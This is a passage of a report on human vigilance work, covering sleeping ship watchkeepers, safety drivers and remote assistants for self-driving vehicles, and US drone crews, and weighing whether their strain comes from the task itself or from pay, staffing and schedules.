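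From 2004 to June 2013, MAIB investigated 12 more groundings in which the watchkeeper had fallen asleep, mainly from fatigue. Nine of the 12 officers had been working six hours on and six off. That may only reflect how common the schedule was on such ships.

MAIB's *Circumvention of navigational safeguards*, a safety notice from November 2023, gives the most recent count. It covers 81 investigations of collisions, groundings and contacts completed since June 2009. Twenty of them, or about a quarter, involved a sole watchkeeper in darkness or poor visibility, a disabled watch alarm, or both. Like other accident counts, it leaves out uneventful watches, so it can't show how much either practice raises the risk. It also combines the two practices, so it can't show which is more common in accidents. The drop from a third in the 2004 study to a quarter does not show an improvement, because the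 earlier figure covered only accidents at night and did not count disabled alarms.

Falling asleep on watch is evidently much more common than running aground. A Project Horizon brochure, which MAIB reprinted with the Danio report, cites research from Cardiff University in which one in four seafarers said they had fallen asleep on watch. In a Swedish study from 2003, 73 percent of officers admitted it in a closed vote. The two groups may have differed in many ways, but the closed vote may also have made officers more candid. Most of these naps must have ended harmlessly, which may be one reason officers don't take the risk more seriously.

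### Kairit, 2024

Shortly before six in the morning on 13 October 2024, the cargo ship Kairit missed a turn in a busy shipping lane between Sweden and Denmark. Swedish traffic controllers had called the ship earlier about another missed turn and thought the officer sounded tired. This time nobody answered, though Danish authorities spent half an hour trying radio calls, radio alarms and a telephone call to the company. The master came up at about 6:50 to start his own watch and found the phone ringing, the alarms sounding and the chief officer asleep in a chair. The ship was 1.5 nautical miles off course and heading for the Danish coast.

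*MV Kairit* (2025), by Malta's Marine Safety Investigation Unit, reports on an incident on a ship that also had two watchkeeping officers. They and the company preferred a schedule in which the chief officer stood watch from midnight to seven and from noon to five, rather than six hours on and six off. This should have given him seven hours off each evening. But the day before the incident, he had been up from about seven in the morning until the ship sailed at ten at night, which left him at most two hours to sleep before a seven-hour watch.

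His recorded rest hours met the legal requirements, and he felt well rested the next morning. The Marine Safety Investigation Unit found no clear sign of long-term fatigue, but did not rule it out because it had no data on how well he had been sleeping. One short night's sleep could be enough to explain what happened.

Unlike Danio, Kairit had a lookout. The chief officer started to feel tired after five and fell asleep shortly after sending the lookout on a routine safety round at about 5:40. The watch alarm was off, and neither officer could remember whether anyone had switched it on.

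The investigators regarded the lookout's absence as a sign of too much work for too few people, not of complacency. But the company could not simply have added another person, because the ship had eight single cabins and already carried eight people. The company later said it had changed the crew to include a third watchkeeping officer. The owners took the ship off the Maltese register less than three weeks after the incident. The Marine Safety Investigation Unit thought Malta's stricter demands may have prompted the company to move its ships to other flags.

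Ships' ability to change flags also helps explain why crewing rules have been hard to tighten. In 2004 MAIB recommended that the British regulator take its findings to the IMO. It wanted every merchant ship over 500 gross tons, except some on limited local routes, to carry two watchkeeping officers as well as the master. Britain proposed such a rule for coastal trade, but too few other countries supported it. MAIB repeated the recommendation after Danio. Britain's own guidance at the time still let coastal ships under 3,000 gross tons (Kairit measured 2,997) sail with two officers if the master kept watch.

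### Solong, 2025

At 9:47 a.m. on 10 March 2025, the container ship Solong hit the tanker Stena Immaculate at 16 knots off the Humber estuary in England. The tanker was at anchor, carrying more than 220,000 barrels of jet fuel. The collision caused an explosion and fire, and killed Mark Pernia, a seaman at Solong's bow. Solong's master, Vladimir Motin, had been the only watchkeeper since seven o'clock, in patchy visibility, according to gCaptain's *Solong and Stena Immaculate Interim Report*.

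A jury convicted Motin of gross negligence manslaughter in February 2026, and he was sentenced to six years in prison. He had told the court that he saw the tanker, tried to switch from autopilot to manual steering about a mile away, and got no response. In *R v Vladimir Motin*, the judge, Baker (2026), found this highly implausible. He thought it more likely that Motin had kept no proper lookout for about 47 minutes and noticed the tanker only at or just before impact. The tanker had been on Solong's radar for about 37 of those minutes.

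The ruling does not mention fatigue or establish what Motin was doing instead of looking out. The chief engineer and the cook were on the bridge with him for 20 to 30 minutes of that time. Having other people there evidently doesn't help much if none of them has the job of looking out.

Motin routinely sailed without the watch alarm. In his sentencing remarks, Baker attributed this to "complacency and arrogance", but did not find that the alarm would have prevented the collision. An officer who is awake but occupied with something else can keep pressing the button that resets it.

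Accident investigators at the MAIB released their first findings in April 2025, in *Solong and Stena Immaculate interim report published* (2025), but do not appear to have published a final report, which may explain more. Until they do, Solong is better evidence of inattention on watch than of exhaustion.

### Why officers switch off the alarm

MAIB found that officers often saw the watch alarm as an unnecessary nuisance. This is understandable where the system needs a button press each time, because an officer has to press the button about 30 times in a six-hour watch at the longest setting and about 120 times at the shortest. For an officer who stays awake, these interruptions are pointless, much like the redundant alarms in a refinery. The alarm helps only if the officer falls asleep, which few expect to do when they start a watch.

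Officers may also be reluctant to use the alarm because it sounds in the master's cabin. On a two-officer ship, the master is the only other watchkeeper and has six hours or less to sleep. A chief officer who misses the warning light while working on a chart could wake him unnecessarily. A considerate officer might turn the alarm off to avoid this, though investigators haven't reported it as a reason.

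Switching the alarm off is also easy and seldom has consequences. MAIB found keys and codes left on the bridge. It also found ships whose voyage recorders did not register whether the alarm was on, so an auditor could not check afterwards. Danio's owners wanted their officers to use the alarm but had no written policy on it, and both officers were new to the company. After the near-grounding, Kairit's company made the alarm a compulsory item in its audits.

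Officers also silence other warnings. MarineLink reported that the cargo ship Scot Explorer's electronic chart displays were on silent when it collided with a gas carrier off Denmark. The master was alone on the bridge and distracted by other duties. In its July 2025 annual report, MAIB said watchkeepers were often reluctant to use alerts that would warn them of trouble, and that future investigations would look into why, according to Nautilus Federation's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist* (2025).

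Andrew Moll, the chief inspector of marine accidents, argued that the problem lies in the job and called for a radical rethink of the watchkeeper's role. In Marine Industry News' *Radical rethink needed for role of human watchkeepers says MAIB*, he said that people "do not make good monitors" and will find other things to do if they have too little to occupy them. His argument is close to the underload account of vigilance, and it would apply equally to a safety driver alone in a self-driving car.

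The accidents only partly support Moll. Scot Explorer's master was distracted by other duties, and Danio's chief officer said he had spent his watch on paperwork, so it isn't clear that either was looking for something to do. Kairit's chief officer had spent at most two hours in bed. A third officer would let such people sleep more, but the watch would be just as empty. Making the watch more engaging would do little for someone who has been up since seven the previous morning.

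### Burnout and leaving the sea

Burnout scores and resignation rates for sole watchkeepers are hard to find. The best-known retention figures cover ships' officers of all kinds, from those on large, well-crewed ships to those who alternate watches with one colleague on a coaster. BIMCO and the International Chamber of Shipping, two shipowners' associations, reported in 2021 that annual turnover among officers had fallen from 8 to 6 percent in about five years. The 6 percent rate is lower than the rate among American airport screeners, even after the screeners' raise.

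Turnover is also hard to define at sea because many officers work on short contracts. Danio's chief officer had signed on for four months, and the officers on Kairit alternated two months on board with two months off. An officer who finds the schedule unbearable can finish the contract and not sign another. Neither these departures nor moves to larger ships with three watchkeepers show up in the figures.

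The officers in these accidents were experienced. Danio's master was 59, Kairit's was 58, and Motin had made his living at sea for 40 years. A survey of such long-serving officers would be open to survivor bias, because it would miss those who had quit. A company that runs some ships with two watchkeeping officers and others with three could learn more by comparing how many officers on each kind refuse another contract, provided that pay and contract length are similar.

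## Safety drivers and remote assistants of self-driving vehicles

A safety driver sits in a self-driving car to watch it and take over if it makes a mistake. A driver who looks up late may have two seconds to act, whereas a ship's officer may still have minutes to change course. Companies use safety drivers while their software is unreliable. Once they trust it enough to leave the driver's seat empty, they rely on remote assistants, who work from an office and help cars that get stuck. Both jobs are new, and one of the most detailed records of a safety driver's shift comes from a fatal crash.

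### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board used the car's sensor data and video of its operator to set out the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

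The operator had to watch the road and the system, take over in an emergency, and mark unusual events on a tablet. Uber told its operators to keep their hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake. She had completed the same 11-mile loop 73 times in self-driving mode. That evening she had been on public roads for 39 minutes, and the car had driven itself for the last 19.

The car was moving for 31.5 of those 39 minutes. She spent nearly 11 of them, or 34 percent, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look down was on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. It lasted 26.5 seconds, enough for the car to travel a third of a mile at the speed limit. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded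 no input from her, and her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down |
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car came out of a curve, and an attentive driver could have seen her |
| About 2 | The last chance to stop in time by braking hard, by NTSB's estimate |
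| 1.2 | The software recognised an emergency but held off braking for a second |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounded |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |
| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph |

The software switched between classifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had added the one-second delay before braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator got no warning during that second. If braking could no longer prevent a crash after it, the system would only sound an alarm and slow the car gently. Uber was therefore relying on the operator to notice the danger unaided. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond.

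### From two operators to one

When the operator joined Uber in June 2017, two people rode in each test car. One sat ready to take over, while the other followed the route on a laptop and made notes. Uber merged the two jobs in September and October 2017, and she began training as a sole operator on 25 October, less than five months before the crash. Uber said that a new tablet made note-taking simple enough for one person, and that the change let it run more cars.

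The NTSB concluded that the change removed a safeguard and gave the remaining operator more to do, including using the tablet, which took her eyes off the road. A second person might have seen Herzberg, and would have reminded the operator of her duties. Uber's second operator was there to work, unlike the visitors on Solong's bridge, and few people would watch television for 11 minutes beside a colleague who was working.

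Uber had no fatigue policy, only a February 2018 memo reminding supervisors that tired operators could go home without being disciplined. But it limited driving to ten hours and required a break after at most four and a half. The NTSB ruled out fatigue as a factor in the Tempe crash. The operator had had time for seven hours' sleep before that day, and for more than 12 hours on each of the two previous nights. The crash is therefore an example of disengagement and poor evidence that the job exhausts people.

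Uber banned phones and had cameras pointing at the operators, but supervisors seldom watched the videos, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber kept no record of how many checks found nothing, so the rate of phone use is unknown. This operator had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of her before the crash.

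### Who was to blame

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, as well as the company's failure to address automation complacency, the tendency to check a system less because it usually works. Other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

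The operator broke a rule she had learned in training, and she could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road. She was already streaming a show when the car reached the public road, so the tedium of that evening's drive can't have led her to start it. But her 73 earlier laps might have, if they taught her that she could look away without consequences.

The case against Uber is that it created a job few people could do well and then removed the safeguards. The NTSB described people as "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. Besides taking away the second operator, Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during self-driving, partly because its radar and the self-driving system's radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10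 mph in the other three.

These two explanations are compatible but lead to different remedies. Dismissing a distracted operator leaves the next one alone with the same task, while emergency braking works whether or not anyone is watching. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

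When Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. A new camera system alerted the crew and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published voluntary guidance in the same month as the NTSB's report. AVSC (2019) recommends having at least two people in the car during early testing and using drivers who expect the technology to fail. It also warns that drivers have to stay vigilant for longer as failures become rarer. This warning is in tension with the advice on crews, because a company that follows that advice could remove the second person just as the driver has less to do.

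### Eight shuttle operators in Sweden

The closest evidence from ordinary shifts comes from a study of three small automated buses in Linköping, which travel at about 13 km/h along a 3.7-kilometre route through a university campus and a suburb. An operator on board watches the road, takes over when necessary and looks after passengers. In *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles*, Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues (2025) studied all eight operators at the site. In 2021 they recorded where the operators looked during the first and last hours of one afternoon shift. In 2023 they followed the operators' sleep, sleepiness and stress for two months.

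The operators' ratings of sleepiness and stress were low. Sleepiness averaged 3.1 out of 9 before shifts and 3.2 after them. Only about 1 percent of the sleepiness ratings reached 7, although the operators had slept for less than six hours before 27 percent of shifts. None of the stress ratings reached the level that counted as stressed.

In the 2021 study, sleepiness rose by about one point over an hour of driving, but it was not significantly higher in the last hour of the shift than in the first. The operators took breaks between drives, which probably helped, as a break did for Mackworth's watchers.

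The researchers also examined the operators' eye movements. They had decided in advance where an operator needed to look at six places on the route. Operators failed to look left in 21 percent of the cases where they should have, right in 38 percent and behind in 58 percent. They also spent 3 percent of their time looking at a phone, though they used it for some work tasks.

Operators divided their attention almost the same way in the first and last hours of the shift. A vigilance decrement would have produced more missed glances late in the shift, so habit or trust in the vehicle explains them better. The shuttles had been running for more than a year by the time of the study. Ahlström and colleagues point out that the operators may also have used peripheral vision, which an eye tracker doesn't register. The study didn't record the same people driving an ordinary bus, so some of the missed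 glances may be normal for bus drivers.

Ahlström and colleagues call their results a best case. The employer had picked the operators from its bus drivers for their good health and dedication. They worked on the shuttles only 60 percent of their working days and drove city buses or trams on the others. On shuttle days, they could take short breaks when they needed them. A company that hired people only to watch, on a fixed rota, might get much worse results. Even these operators, who were rested and calm, often failed to look, so an employer can't assume that contented staff are watching closely.

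### Waymo's plan for tired test drivers

Waymo, Google's sister company, published *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, 2022), which proposes ways to prevent, monitor and reduce fatigue among people who test self-driving cars. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Explains How It Keeps Test Drivers Attentive & Safe From Fatigue* (2022) describes the framework's five parts.

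Training teaches drivers to avoid fatigue through good habits, recognise it and respond to it. This may help them arrive rested, but it can't make an uneventful drive more interesting.

The second is a regular online survey in which drivers rate their own alertness. Supervisors can respond to a bad rating with a break or some exercise. The evidence on the accuracy of self-ratings is mixed. Ahlström and colleagues cite research in which people judged their own sleepiness well, but the tired Swedish air traffic controllers in Peukert's tests seemed to judge theirs poorly. Waymo says it doesn't use the answers to measure performance, and the surveys depend on drivers believing that.

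The third part is cameras, with software that can sound a tone, vibrate the seat and flash a light when it detects signs of fatigue. It can also send live video to a person elsewhere who judges whether the driver is fit to continue. Live checks are a clear improvement on Uber's occasional reviews of old recordings, but they create another watching job. Francesca Favaro, who led Waymo's research on safety practices, told Axios in *Smart cars' biggest safety risk* (2022) that such cameras can help but that technology alone isn't the solution.

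The fourth part gives drivers small mental tasks on monotonous stretches. Either the driver or the software can start one. CleanTechnica describes something like a quiz about the weather or road conditions, which the driver answers with a button on the steering wheel. (This part also includes an extra alert for drivers who may have switched off the self-driving mode by accident.)

There is a reasonable case for giving drivers extra tasks. In the simulator study described in *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability* (2021), the researchers expected, based on earlier experiments, that people with nothing else to do would show passive fatigue within as little as 15 minutes. But in Molloy and Parasuraman's flight simulation, extra tasks made people worse at noticing a failure. The content of the task probably matters, because a question about the road ahead makes a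 driver look at the road, while a puzzle on a screen draws the driver's eyes away from it. Researchers have also tried conversation with a chatbot as a remedy for passive fatigue (*Small Talk, Big Impact*, 2025).

Finally, Waymo adjusts schedules so that drivers get enough breaks and time off, and gives other work to anyone too tired to drive that day. Of Waymo's measures, this one is best supported by evidence from other jobs. Ahlström and colleagues cite a study of London bus drivers which found that having less than 11 hours off between shifts, or working six or more days without a rest day, predicted sleepiness at work.

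Waymo bases its argument for active measures, such as the mental tasks, on more than ten years of its own road tests. But it is hard to tell from a company's records how alert the same drivers would have been without the programme. Favaro and colleagues presented the framework as a proposal. A fair test would assign some drivers to the tasks at random and compare them with the other drivers on how fast they take over, how often they look away and how tired they feel.

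### Asleep in San Francisco, stretched in Houston

Two Tesla passengers' accounts suggest that the problems seen in Tempe persist. In November 2025, Electrek's *Tesla Robotaxi ‘safety driver’ caught sleeping on video* reported that a passenger in San Francisco had filmed the safety driver asleep. The passenger said that the driver nodded off at least three times and that the car's attention alarm woke him each time. The passenger had complained to Tesla more than a week before the article and had heard nothing. Another customer described a similar ride, probably with the same driver.

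Unlike a ship's watch alarm that has been left off, this alarm woke the driver, but only after he had stopped watching. Apparently nothing took him off the road after the first time he fell asleep. The video covers only one man, so it doesn't indicate how many safety drivers fall asleep. It also can't show whether he was short of sleep, worn down by the monotony or ill.

The second account comes from Javier Medrano, who managed Tesla's test fleet in Houston until the company dismissed him in May 2025. Electrek's *Tesla self-driving manager describes scary conditions in robotaxi testing* reported on his lawsuit in July 2026. He alleges that Tesla raised his load from 15 cars and their operators, its own safety limit for one manager, to 38, over three shifts covering the whole day. He says that test drivers averaged 60 to 80 hours a week and were on call at weekends. He also says that when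 a test car hit someone at 2:05 one morning in March 2025, he took the emergency call while still asleep, gave unsafe guidance and remembered none of it afterwards.

These claims come from one side of a dispute over a dismissal, and no court has tested them. Tesla did not respond to Electrek's request for comment. If the claims are true, the hours alone could explain the exhaustion. An 80-hour week would tire people in almost any job, and is close to the 84 hours that ships' officers work when alternating six hours on and six hours off.

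Medrano's duties included auditing camera footage. If all 38 cars ran around the clock, they would record 912 hours of video a day, and watching 1 percent of it would take about nine hours. But having more supervisors wouldn't guarantee good oversight. In Tempe, Uber had 16 supervisors for 254 operators, about one for every 16, and the supervisors still rarely looked at the video.

### From the driver's seat to a desk

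Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares remote assistance to phoning a friend. The car keeps driving itself and contacts a person when it needs help, so the assistant doesn't have to watch an empty road for hours in case something goes wrong. The job may be more like call-centre work, where the strain depends on how fast the calls arrive.

In February 2026, Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions about this work to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published what it learned in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

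| Subject | What the companies said |
|---|---|
| How often assistants step in | All seven refused to say |
| Where assistants work | Only Waymo uses staff abroad, who make up half of its assistants; some are in the Philippines |
| Driving licences | Waymo's staff abroad need a local licence, not an American one; nearly all assistants elsewhere hold an American one |
| What assistants can do | Mostly advise the car; Tesla's can also drive it at up to 10 mph |
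| Usual delay in one direction | From 0.08 to 0.3 seconds among the companies that gave figures; Aurora and Tesla gave none |

All seven companies withheld the figure that matters most for strain, which is how often their cars ask for help. If one assistant covers 40 cars and each asks every two hours, a request comes every three minutes and the assistant is busy all shift. If each asks once in 20 hours, a request comes every half hour, and the job is again mostly waiting. These rates are only examples, and the real one could be outside this range. Markey's report also leaves out staff totals, shift lengths, workload per assistant and training, though the companies' letters may say more.

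It is also unknown how much night work remote assistants do. In summer, 8 a.m. in San Francisco is 11 p.m. in Manila, so assistants in the Philippines who cover the Californian working day have to work through the night. Those who cover the Californian night, from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m., would work from 2 p.m. to 9 p.m. Manila time. Employing people abroad could therefore reduce or increase night work, depending on the rota.

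Assistants may also get blamed for decisions they only partly control. The companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But in a case the NTSB investigated, a Waymo car relied on wrong information from an assistant and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. An assistant sees the road only through the car's cameras, with a slight delay, and usually can't brake. In Karasek's terms this is low control, which would be most stressful when requests come quickly.

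Rules and research have been slow to cover the remote job. SAE's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020) covers test drivers inside the vehicle but not remote driving. The US truck safety regulator, FMCSA, has since hired the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute to study people who work with self-driving trucks, in the cab or remotely. The institute will use interviews and simulator tests to collect data on their workload, fatigue, alertness and distraction (FMCSA, 2025). Researchers can compare the two jobs fairly in a simulator, but a few sessions can't show who will burn out or resign within a year.

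### Pay, burnout and leaving

Markey's office gives no pay, turnover or burnout figures for remote assistants. Ahlström and colleagues measured stress among shuttle operators but not burnout. The site they studied opened in March 2020, and by October 2023 only one of its eight operators had been replaced, a turnover rate of roughly 3.5 percent a year. One more departure would have doubled that rate, and the operators were handpicked bus drivers who spent much of their time on other vehicles.

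Turnover rates for safety drivers would be hard to interpret because the job is meant to disappear. Uber closed its Tempe operation two months after the crash and laid off the operator. Such closures would raise turnover sharply, whatever staff thought of the work. Many safety drivers may also leave or move to a remote desk before they have done the job long enough to burn out.

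## Whether the strain comes from the task or from pay, status and schedules

Strain, turnover and attention differ across these jobs in ways that are hard to explain with a single cause. Refinery operators in the United States sleep badly but stay in the job for decades. Many airport screeners in the 1990s left within months. The shuttle operators in Linköping were calm and rarely quit, but they often failed to look where they should have.

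### Three explanations

Watching may itself be stressful. Thompson, Lopez and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations*, argue that a monotonous task becomes stressful when the person must also stay highly alert. If so, watchers should be more strained than colleagues who have the same pay and schedule but do other work. The strain should also grow with time on watch, and a raise should do little to relieve it.

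Another possibility is that the strain comes from poor pay and working conditions rather than from watching itself. Employers need someone there day and night, but they may not want to pay much, or hire many people, for work in which little happens. If this is the cause, a mechanic on the same rota should be as strained as the watcher, and a well-paid watcher who works days should be fine.

The task and the conditions could also interact. Watching an empty screen may be bearable after a full night's sleep but close to unbearable after four hours of sleep. Watchers would then be much more strained than other workers under bad conditions, but only slightly more under good ones.

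The table gives invented exhaustion scores, on a scale from 0 to 30, for each case. It also includes the case where the task and the conditions each add some strain without interacting.

| Cause of the strain | Other work, good conditions | Watching, good conditions | Other work, bad conditions | Watching, bad conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task | 10 | 16 | 10 | 16 |
| The conditions | 10 | 10 | 16 | 16 |
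| Both, separately | 10 | 13 | 13 | 16 |
| Both, interacting | 10 | 11 | 11 | 16 |

A survey of watchers in bad conditions gives a score of 16 whichever explanation is right, so it can't distinguish between them. Much of the field evidence comes from such surveys. The useful studies also cover one of the other columns.

### Four outcomes with different causes

People often use "strain" and "burnout" to mean four different things: quitting, exhaustion, sleepiness on duty and disengagement. Unlike sleepiness, fatigue often takes two weeks of good sleep to go away, according to the Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand's *Shiftwork and sleep*.

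| Job | Pay and status | Schedule | People on watch | Events | Clearest problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCTV operator (Britain) | Low pay in the 1990s | Often 12-hour shifts | One to a few | From one every six hours to two an hour | Disengagement, distress at violence |
| Airport screener | Low pay in the US until 2001, federal pay scales since 2023 | Shifts, some part-time | A team | Several bags a minute, almost never a bomb | Quitting |
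| Refinery operator | About twice the US median | 12-hour days and nights | Often one per console | Small corrections, rare alarm floods | Poor sleep |
| Air traffic controller at night | Nearly three times the US median | Rotating, with short rests | Sometimes one | Few aircraft | Sleepiness |
| Ship's officer | Officer's rank | Often six hours on, six off | Often one | Hours can pass with none | Falling asleep |
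| Safety driver | Little published | Up to ten hours' driving a day at Uber | One or two | From several a trip to almost none | Disengagement |
| US drone crew | Military pay and rank | Rotating days, evenings and nights | Two | Long surveillance, occasional strikes | Exhaustion |

Quitting seems to depend mostly on pay, and sleepiness mostly on the schedule, since well-paid controllers get as sleepy at five in the morning as anyone else. Disengagement isn't closely tied to pay or schedule. It appeared among both poorly paid CCTV operators and rested, handpicked shuttle operators, whose jobs all involved long periods when little happened. The cause of exhaustion is the hardest to identify, because researchers have measured exhaustion well in only a few of these jobs.

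But with only seven jobs, such patterns could easily be due to chance. The best-paid jobs also require long training and give people more control over what happens, so pay may not explain the difference. Comparisons within one occupation are more informative, and the US Air Force has made several.

### US Air Force drone crews

A drone crew is a pilot and a sensor operator who sit side by side in a ground control station, often in the United States, and control an aircraft on the other side of the world. The pilot is usually an officer. The sensor operator is an enlisted airman who runs the cameras and guides the weapons. The crew may watch a building or a road for most of a shift, and may then have to kill someone there and inspect the damage on screen. Until 2018, crews flew the Predator as well as the larger Reaper.

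Drone crews have military pay and rank, so they are a useful contrast with CCTV operators and screeners. They also can't resign whenever they like. New drone pilots owe the Air Force six years of service after initial training, so an exhausted pilot may remain in the job for years.

*Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) compares surveys of Predator and Reaper crews from 2010 and 2012. In both surveys, crews answered questions about the main sources of stress at work and completed standard questionnaires on distress and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

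| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 670 | 1,094 |
| Estimated response rate | 39% | 49% |
| High distress | About 20% | 11% |
| Severe PTSD symptoms | 5% | 2% |
| On evening or night shifts | 43% | 82% |
| Working over 50 hours a week | 35% | 39% |
| Over two years in the post | 64% | 42% |

In both the 2010 and 2012 surveys, crews complained most about short staffing, long hours and rotating shifts. In 2012, extra administrative duties joined these top complaints. Combat was not among the top stressors in either survey. The article's introduction lists the need for sustained vigilance as one of the main stressors in 2010, but it is missing from the article's table of the 2010 answers and from the 2012 list.

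In 2012, people who worked more than 50 hours a week had about twice the odds of high distress, as did those on evening or night shifts and those with more than two years in the post. The odds did not differ significantly between pilots and sensor operators. These results favour the explanation that the strain comes from working conditions rather than the task, although the estimate for evening and night shifts is very imprecise and could be as low as 1.04 times the odds.

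The fall in distress between the surveys is harder to interpret. Far more people worked evenings or nights in 2012, which should have increased distress, but fewer had been in the post for over two years, which should have reduced it. The Air Force had also given some units their own psychologists and made some rotas more predictable. Researchers handed out paper forms in 2010 and used a website in 2012, which may have changed who answered and how frankly.

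Air & Space Forces Magazine reported on Air Force surveys of more than 800 drone crew members between 2009 and 2011, in which 46 percent of Predator and Reaper pilots had high operational stress. The main causes included the "mind numbing" task of staying vigilant for hours, as well as long working hours, frequent shift changes and short staffing. Among crews of the Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance drone, 44 percent of pilots and 48 percent of sensor operators had high stress, so the job seems to be stressful even without weapons.

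### What crews told GAO

GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) describes 14 focus groups with 105 pilots and sensor operators at three bases. In 13 of the groups, people said shift work had harmed their family or social life. On days off, people on the midnight shift had to choose between keeping their sleep schedule and seeing their families. One said, "I destroy my circadian rhythm to spend time with my kids." In 12 groups, people said that frequent shift rotation was a key difficulty and that it was hard to get enough sleep. The Air Force had planned to rotate schedules every four to six months, but they rotated every five to eight weeks.

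Crews also complained about childcare, health services and remote bases, which are real burdens but unrelated to what is on the screen. Junior airmen at Creech, in Nevada, had to live about 50 miles away, a journey of 63 minutes by car or 105 by shuttle each way.

In 13 of the 14 focus groups, people said that seeing or causing violence did psychological harm. This can be consistent with the surveys, because Chappelle and colleagues asked for each person's top three stressors, and combat can harm someone without being among them. The count of groups also doesn't show how many people agreed, since only one or two in each group may have raised the point. GAO warns that focus groups can't measure how common a problem is.

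In September 2019 the Air Force had 1,320 drone pilots for 1,652 posts and 919 sensor operators for 1,277 posts, shortfalls of 20 and 28 percent. It planned to let units alternate between combat and training by 2024 but needed more people to do so.

Crews' complaints don't necessarily show what harms them most. Commanders sent out the 2012 survey and told crews that the results would help leaders understand the crews' stress. So crews may have named problems that a commander could fix, such as staffing, and taken the long hours of watching for granted.

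### The same aircraft under different conditions

Some of the best evidence that working conditions cause the strain comes from comparing full-time active-duty crews with National Guard and Reserve crews, who fly the same aircraft. For *Facets of Occupational Burnout*, Ouma, Chappelle and Salinas (2011) surveyed 296 active-duty and 130 Guard and Reserve crew members with Maslach's questionnaire.

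| | Active duty | Guard and Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| High exhaustion | 26% | 14% |
| High cynicism | 16% | 7% |
| Low sense of effectiveness | 5% | 2% |
| Average exhaustion score (0 to 30) | 13.6 | 10.5 |

If the task alone caused exhaustion, the two groups should have had similar scores. More than half of the active-duty crews worked over 50 hours a week, compared with about a fifth of the others. The published figures for active-duty hours add up to 109 percent, so this gap is approximate. Active-duty crews were also more likely to complain about remote bases, unclear careers and assignments they hadn't chosen. Both groups worked a similar mix of shifts, and about half of each blamed shift work for at least a moderate amount of their stress.

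But hours also affect how long a person watches, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the task from the conditions. The Guard and Reserve crews were also older, with about half over 40, compared with about a fifth of active-duty crews. Some people join the Guard after leaving active duty, and those who hated the work would probably not have carried on with it there.

Although many were exhausted, few people in either group felt ineffective, so watching evidently doesn't have to make people feel useless. Drone crews may avoid that feeling because they often see the results of their work.

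Comparing crews with mechanics tests the effect of the task more directly. *A Survey of Fatigue* (Thompson and Tvaryanas, 2006) covered 172 Air Force shift workers, who were crews and mechanics from either a drone squadron or AWACS, a crewed radar aircraft. The drone squadron was more fatigued than the AWACS group, but its mechanics were about as fatigued as its crews. Since mechanics don't spend their shifts watching a video feed, this suggests the extra fatigue came from something the whole squadron shared, such as workload or short staffing.

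This comparison has a serious problem, because all 26 drone mechanics were working in Iraq, while 25 of the 31 drone crew members were in Nevada. The war may have tired the mechanics as much as watching tired the crews. AWACS crews also include people who watch radar, so comparing them with drone crews doesn't isolate the effect of watching either.

### When pay changes but the task stays the same

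Screeners left less often after raises in San Francisco and at TSA, and drone sensor operators show a similar pattern. By 2016, according to GAO, only 44 percent of eligible sensor operators finishing their first term reenlisted, 19 percentage points below the average for comparable enlisted aircrew. The Air Force gave them extra monthly pay from November 2017 and offered reenlistment bonuses from October 2018.

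| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019, to May |
|---|---|---|---|
| First term | 42% | 56% | 64% |
| Second term | 60% | 80% | 79% |
| Third term or later | 83% | 84% | 85% |

In 2019, 77 of the 120 eligible first-term operators reenlisted. At the 2017 rate, 50 would have done so. The change is too large to be due to chance, but pay may not be the only cause. The Air Force was also carrying out more than 140 measures to improve crews' lives, and reenlistment may have been recovering from an unusually low point.

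Senior sensor operators told GAO that the bonuses were too small to affect their decisions. Private contractors were offering experienced operators more than $100,000 a year. The reenlistment rate for people in their third term or later hardly changed, which fits the operators' account. Extra pay may matter most to people who have not yet committed to a military career.

*Federal managers play a key but forgotten role in job satisfaction*, a March 2024 *Government Executive* commentary on TSA's staffing problems, argues that raises have little effect on satisfaction and that managers matter more. It also says that when everyone gets the same raise, poor performers tend to stay and the best people leave.

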